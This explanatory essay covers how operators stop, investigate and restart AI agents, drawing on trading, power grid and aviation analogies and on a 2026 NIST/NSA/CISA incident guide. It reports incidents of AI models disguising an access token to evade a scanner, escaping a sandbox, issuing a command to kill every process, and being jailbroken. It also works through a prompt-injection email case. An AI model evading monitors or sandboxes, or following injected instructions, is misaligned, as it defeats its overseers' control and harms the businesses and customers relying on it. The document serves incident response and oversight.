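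These two risks partly offset each other. If the whole market had fallen by 1 per cent, Knight would have lost about $35 million on the shares it held but gained about $31.5 million on those it had sold short. Knight faced a bigger danger because its own trades had distorted prices. They contributed to moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 stocks, and more than 10 per cent in 37 of those. Buying tends to push a price up and selling to push it down, so prices were likely to move back against Knight once its orders stopped.

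Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about 7 cents for every dollar of these positions. It also paid $12 million to settle SEC charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Stopping first would still have helped a lot. If the positions grew at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have left Knight with a ninth of them, and a proportional loss would have been about $51 million. But Knight would still have had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars of shares while their prices moved. A wrong refund of $30, by contrast, doesn't grow if it is left until the next morning.

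Perez imagines an agent that sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. As at Knight, stopping the agent would not restore the original holdings, and buying them back could be slow and costly.

### Power, locks and deadlines

An agent that controls equipment can also leave behind a condition that is safe only for a while. If its operator freezes it while a battery storing 100 megawatt-hours is supplying 50 megawatts to an electricity network, the battery may simply carry on at that rate. The time until it is empty is

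$$t = \frac{E}{P} = \frac{100\ \text{MWh}}{50\ \text{MW}} = 2\ \text{hours}$$

where $E$ is the stored energy and $P$ the power. The operator has two hours to find another supply, or less if demand changes in the meantime. In this respect the operator is like the pilot of a glider, who can think only for as long as the height lasts.

Perez imagines a more extreme case, in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to return to full capacity. A shutdown on that scale happened without any AI in September 2026, when a bloom of cyanobacteria stopped most of Israel's desalination.

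Stopping an agent can also interrupt a service that people need. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Even an office agent can cause trouble while frozen if it holds a database lock. Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to avoid long transactions because they delay other work, and a frozen agent's transaction lasts at least as long as the freeze unless the database ends it. If the agent has locked Ana's customer record, the website may be unable to take her next order, or an employee to correct her refund. Killing the agent may be less disruptive than freezing it in this case, because killing it would normally release the lock.

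How long an agent can stay stopped also depends on its deadlines. An online shop in the EU generally has 14 days to repay a customer who cancels a purchase, so the refund agent can stand idle for several days. An agent preparing a bid due at noon may be able to stop for only minutes.

| Task | What continues after the stop | How long the operator can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | Almost nothing | Indefinitely |
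| Paying refunds | Customers' wait for their money | Usually days |
| Submitting a bid | The deadline | Until shortly before it |
| Running the battery | The battery's discharge | Two hours in the example |
| Trading shares | Price changes | Perhaps minutes |
| Flying an airliner with working engines | Fuel use | Until the fuel runs low |

### Finishing, handing over or stopping at once

The operator can let the agent finish its current step, hand the task to something simpler, or stop immediately and accept the mess.

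Finishing a step makes sense if it is short, nothing suggests it is wrong, and completing it would leave things in a better condition. For example, an agent that has closed one water main should probably open the other before it stops. The operator should still set a time limit, because a faulty agent may never finish. Knight's old code could not detect when an order was complete, so waiting for it to finish would not have helped.

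Handing over suits tasks that need constant attention. The fallback might be a small conventional program that gradually reduces the battery's output while the network operator starts another power station. For a trading agent, it could be a program that can only reduce positions. The fallback shouldn't rely on the agent or on data that may have caused the fault. If the agent failed because of a faulty meter, a fallback that reads the same meter will probably make the same mistake.

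People can also take over when the agent is stopped, but they may not keep up. An employee who takes three minutes per refund can issue 160 in an eight-hour day, while the agent issues 9,600. The shop would have to start with the customers who had waited longest.

Stopping at once is best in the same cases as an immediate kill, when the agent is doing serious damage or the operator no longer trusts the runtime. It is best for the refund agent if the agent is paying the wrong customers, because it gives away $600 a minute and a few half-finished refunds cost the shop very little. The battery's operator can also freeze the agent immediately, but then has two hours to bring in a fallback, which is not enough time to build one.

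## Examining the stopped agent and restarting it

Once the shop has stopped the refund agent, it can spend days finding out why the agent paid the wrong customers. Staff can read everything the agent read, copy the stopped agent, and test explanations on the copy without issuing real refunds. A flight crew must diagnose a fault using only its instruments, before the aircraft runs out of fuel or altitude.

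Pilots in flight can test an explanation for a fault only on the aircraft they are flying. On the flight from Denpasar, the captain restored power to the stabiliser motor and the fault returned, which confirmed that he had been right to cut the power. When the Ethiopian crew restored power to their stabiliser motor, MCAS pushed the aircraft into its final dive. An operator can test an explanation on a copy of an agent and, if the test goes wrong, delete the copy and make another.

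### What to preserve

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Killing its process erases whatever was only in memory, and a restarted container usually begins with a clean disk. An employee who corrects the database too soon may also overwrite the entries that show what went wrong, so the shop should copy its records before making repairs.

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends capturing an agent's state before isolating it. If the refund agent kept working while the shop spent one minute copying its state, it would issue 20 more refunds. Freezing the agent first lets the shop make the copy without more refunds going out.

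| Evidence | What it can show | How the shop could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | What the model read and requested | A kill, if the history was only in memory |
| The model's working text | What the model wrote before choosing an action | The runtime or the model's provider doesn't keep it |
| Runtime log | Which tool calls ran, failed or met a refusal | Automatic deletion of old logs |
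| Memory snapshot | Unsaved data and unanswered requests | A kill or a power cut |
| Payment provider's records | Which payments went through | The provider's own deletion schedule |
| Versions of the model, instructions and code | What the shop has to rebuild for a test | An automatic update |

The working text can reveal why an agent acted as it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt for containing an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program rejoin them while running. It stated in its working text and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Without those statements, investigators would have had to infer the purpose from the code.

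A model's working text may leave out what actually determined an action. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. The independent evidence is in the logs of the systems the agent acted on. For the refund agent, these are mainly the payment provider's records.

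Operators may need to keep those logs for months. The same article reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A service that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the tip before anyone discovered it.

There may also be more evidence than anyone can read. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site reconstructing what OpenAI's agents had done. They relied heavily on AI tools to make sense of the transcripts, according to ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*. Perez notes that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need nearly five working weeks to read them all.

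### Testing explanations on a copy

Suppose the shop has two possible explanations for the wrong payments. Either its updated customer look-up returns the wrong account, or a customer's email contains hidden instructions that the model followed. The conversation history shows that the agent had both used the updated look-up and read the email before its first wrong payment, so reading the history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

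To find out, the staff give a copy of the agent the history up to the moment before the first wrong payment and let it continue. They run the copy 20 times unchanged, then 20 times with the old look-up, then 20 times without the email. The results might look like this:

| Version of the copy | Runs with a wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| Old look-up restored | 17 of 20 |
| Email removed | 0 of 20 |

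The email is the likely cause. Changing one thing at a time matters because if the shop had restored the look-up and removed the email together, it would have learned only that one of them caused the problem.

The copy must not reach any live service. A copied worker may contain a valid access token and a payment it was about to send, which it will try to send when it resumes. Salesforce's *Identify and Contain an Incident*, a general course in computer security, describes installing an isolated copy on separate hardware for investigation. The shop should also remove the tokens and give the copy stand-ins for the payment provider, the database and the email service. If the model runs on another company's servers, the copy still needs a connection to those servers, but to nothing else.

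According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left machines in Anthropic's own tests connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Blocking the network before starting a copy of the stopped agent is therefore much safer than just telling the copy that it is in a simulation.

Stand-ins can also hide a fault. A simulated payment provider that always responds immediately won't reproduce an error that occurs only when the real provider is slow.

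### When the fault doesn't come back

A new run from the same starting point may turn out differently from the recorded run, because models usually choose each piece of text partly at random and the provider may have changed the model since the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop listed this as an obstacle to reproducing AI incidents.

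One clean run after a repair therefore proves little. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no fault in $n$ independent runs is

$$P = (1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in one run in ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of being clean even if the repair did nothing. The shop would need 29 runs to bring the chance of all of them being clean after a failed repair below 5 per cent. A very rare fault may take thousands of runs to appear, so the recorded history may be the only good evidence.

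OpenAI used replays to decide whether to restore access to its internal model. The company had paused access after several incidents, including one in which the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them with the new safeguards.

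The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that the model didn't always attempt the same action again, so some of the replays may have been clean by chance. One of the misses it rated low severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

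### An order for restarting

When the shop knows the cause, it could restart the refund agent in this order:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, histories and database before anyone changes them.
2. **Confirm containment.** Check that no worker, queued job or copied credential can still act.
3. **Reconcile external state.** Settle the half-finished refunds and make the database agree with the provider's records.
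4. **Fix the cause.** Test the repair on a copy.
5. **Refresh credentials and information.** Issue new tokens and replace what the agent knew with current records.
6. **Resume at a low rate.** Start slowly, and have people check the results.

Containment comes before reconciliation because a stray worker process could change the accounts while employees were balancing them. New access tokens come after the repair because issuing them earlier would restore a faulty agent's access.

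Stale information is easy to overlook. If an agent stops on Monday with Ana's refund unpaid and an employee pays her on Tuesday, the agent's history on Wednesday still lists the refund as unpaid. The model's input won't show that two days have passed unless the runtime adds that information. The shop would do better to keep the old history as evidence and start the agent in a new conversation with current records. This also avoids resuming through a framework that may repeat finished actions.

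At two refunds a minute, the agent makes 120 in the first hour. By the formula, an agent that gets one refund in 40 wrong still has a 5 per cent chance of getting all 120 right. At full speed, that agent would pay the wrong customer every two minutes. The shop should therefore keep checking samples as it raises the limit.

### The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a guide to incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The agencies were NIST, NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity). The guide contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" because it is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

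The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that use them. The table compares the guide with the restart order above, using the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Step in the restart | Closest stage in the guide | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Respond | Adds the model's weights and saved versions from training |
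| Confirm containment | Respond and Recover | Adds pausing similar agents and testing the shutdown controls |
| Reconcile external state | Report | Operators notify affected parties, but have no separate step for settling accounts |
| Fix the cause | Recover | Adds rebuilding from verified copies and replaying the incident |
| Refresh credentials and information | Respond | Covers revoking exposed credentials, not stale information |
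| Resume at a low rate | None | Requires a recorded decision and a statement of the remaining risk |

The guide's stages begin long before a stop, with limits on access and rehearsals of the response. An organization that doesn't think about evidence until after it has stopped an agent may find that its runtime never saved any. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, which is sensible when AI tools read the transcripts.

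A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The shop can't preserve them if it rents the model from another company. It can record the model's version, but the provider may later withdraw that version.

The missing low-rate step may matter less in a laboratory, where an operator can restart one test run, than for an agent that handles customers' money. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior leaders should let a run resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, but their approval doesn't limit the damage if they are wrong.

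The guide's definition of an incident also excludes actions that an attacker instructed the agent to take. The refund agent's wrong payments could count as an incident if the model made them unprompted, but not if hidden instructions in an email caused them. The shop can't tell which happened until it investigates, so it should preserve the same evidence either way.

NIST plans further guidance on agents and logging, MeriTalk reports. According to National Law Review, the voluntary practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Existing law provides little other guidance, since none of the forty instruments Perez examined fully specifies what an operator must preserve or when a system may resume.

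### How aviation pauses between flights

Engineers can examine a landed aircraft for as long as they need. The Lion Air aircraft spent the night before its last flight on the ground in Jakarta. Engineers had time to investigate, but they didn't find the faulty sensor because the captain's incomplete report lacked the evidence that would have pointed them to it.

Regulators could have grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Instead, on 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The aircraft kept flying for another four months, until the Ethiopian Airlines crash. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

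The US grounding lasted until 18 November 2020, about 20 months. In that time Boeing rewrote the software and regulators tested it in simulators and in flight. The FAA's directive ending the grounding set these conditions:

- New software makes MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.
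- Every aircraft has a working alert for disagreement between the sensors.
- Airlines separate some of the wiring to the stabiliser motor and revise the crew's checklists.
- Each aircraft passes a sensor test and makes a flight without passengers before it returns to service.

The FAA also required new pilot training, including time in a simulator. Passenger flights resumed in Brazil on 9 December 2020 and in the United States on 29 December. The European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023.

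Investigators preserved the flight recorders, engineers fixed the cause, and airlines checked each aircraft before using it. Restarting an agent follows a similar order. In aviation, too, stopping can come before diagnosis, but only for aircraft that have landed, and the pause came too late to help the two crews whose flights provided the evidence.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

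Restarting training poses a problem that restarting the refund agent doesn't. If a model earned rewards by breaking out of its sandbox, training may have made it more likely to try again, and repairing the sandbox doesn't undo that. The developer may have to return to a version saved before the incident. Punishing only the attempts that a monitor catches could teach the model to hide its attempts. According to National Law Review, the agencies' guide therefore calls for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

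OpenAI restarted training of its most capable models in August, but paused it again after an agent got past its sandbox's filter on 20 September. Either the checks in August had missed the weakness or somebody introduced it afterwards. Both pauses mainly delayed OpenAI's own work, because customers weren't yet using the models in training.

### Stopping a model that other people use

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 affected many more people. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier with safeguards that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to selected organisations. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't pick out the foreign nationals whom the US government had barred.

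According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the government issued its order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, saying that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June with government approval, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its few users individually.

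Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time and that government testers found its safeguards very strong. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique, not others users might discover. In the letter lifting the restrictions, the Commerce Secretary also cited a pledge by Anthropic to "proactively deter and address security risks", according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

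The new safeguards inconvenienced users with harmless requests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards would block more cybersecurity tasks. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services also had to wait for those services to restore access.

If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, all three workers would have stopped at their next call to the model, although nothing was wrong with them. Some refunds would probably have been left half finished. The model was unavailable for 19 days, longer than the EU's usual 14-day deadline for repaying a customer. To match the agent's normal output, the shop would have needed 60 employees paying refunds by hand.

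The shop could instead have switched the agent to another model, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the shop would need to test the replacement on a copy first, preferably before it lost the original.

Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that operators who can't see how far an AI incident extends may suspend more of a system than necessary. Anthropic had a related problem in June, when it knew which users the order covered but couldn't separate them from the rest. A provider that can isolate a single account or type of request has a better chance of stopping one faulty agent without also stopping the shop's agent.
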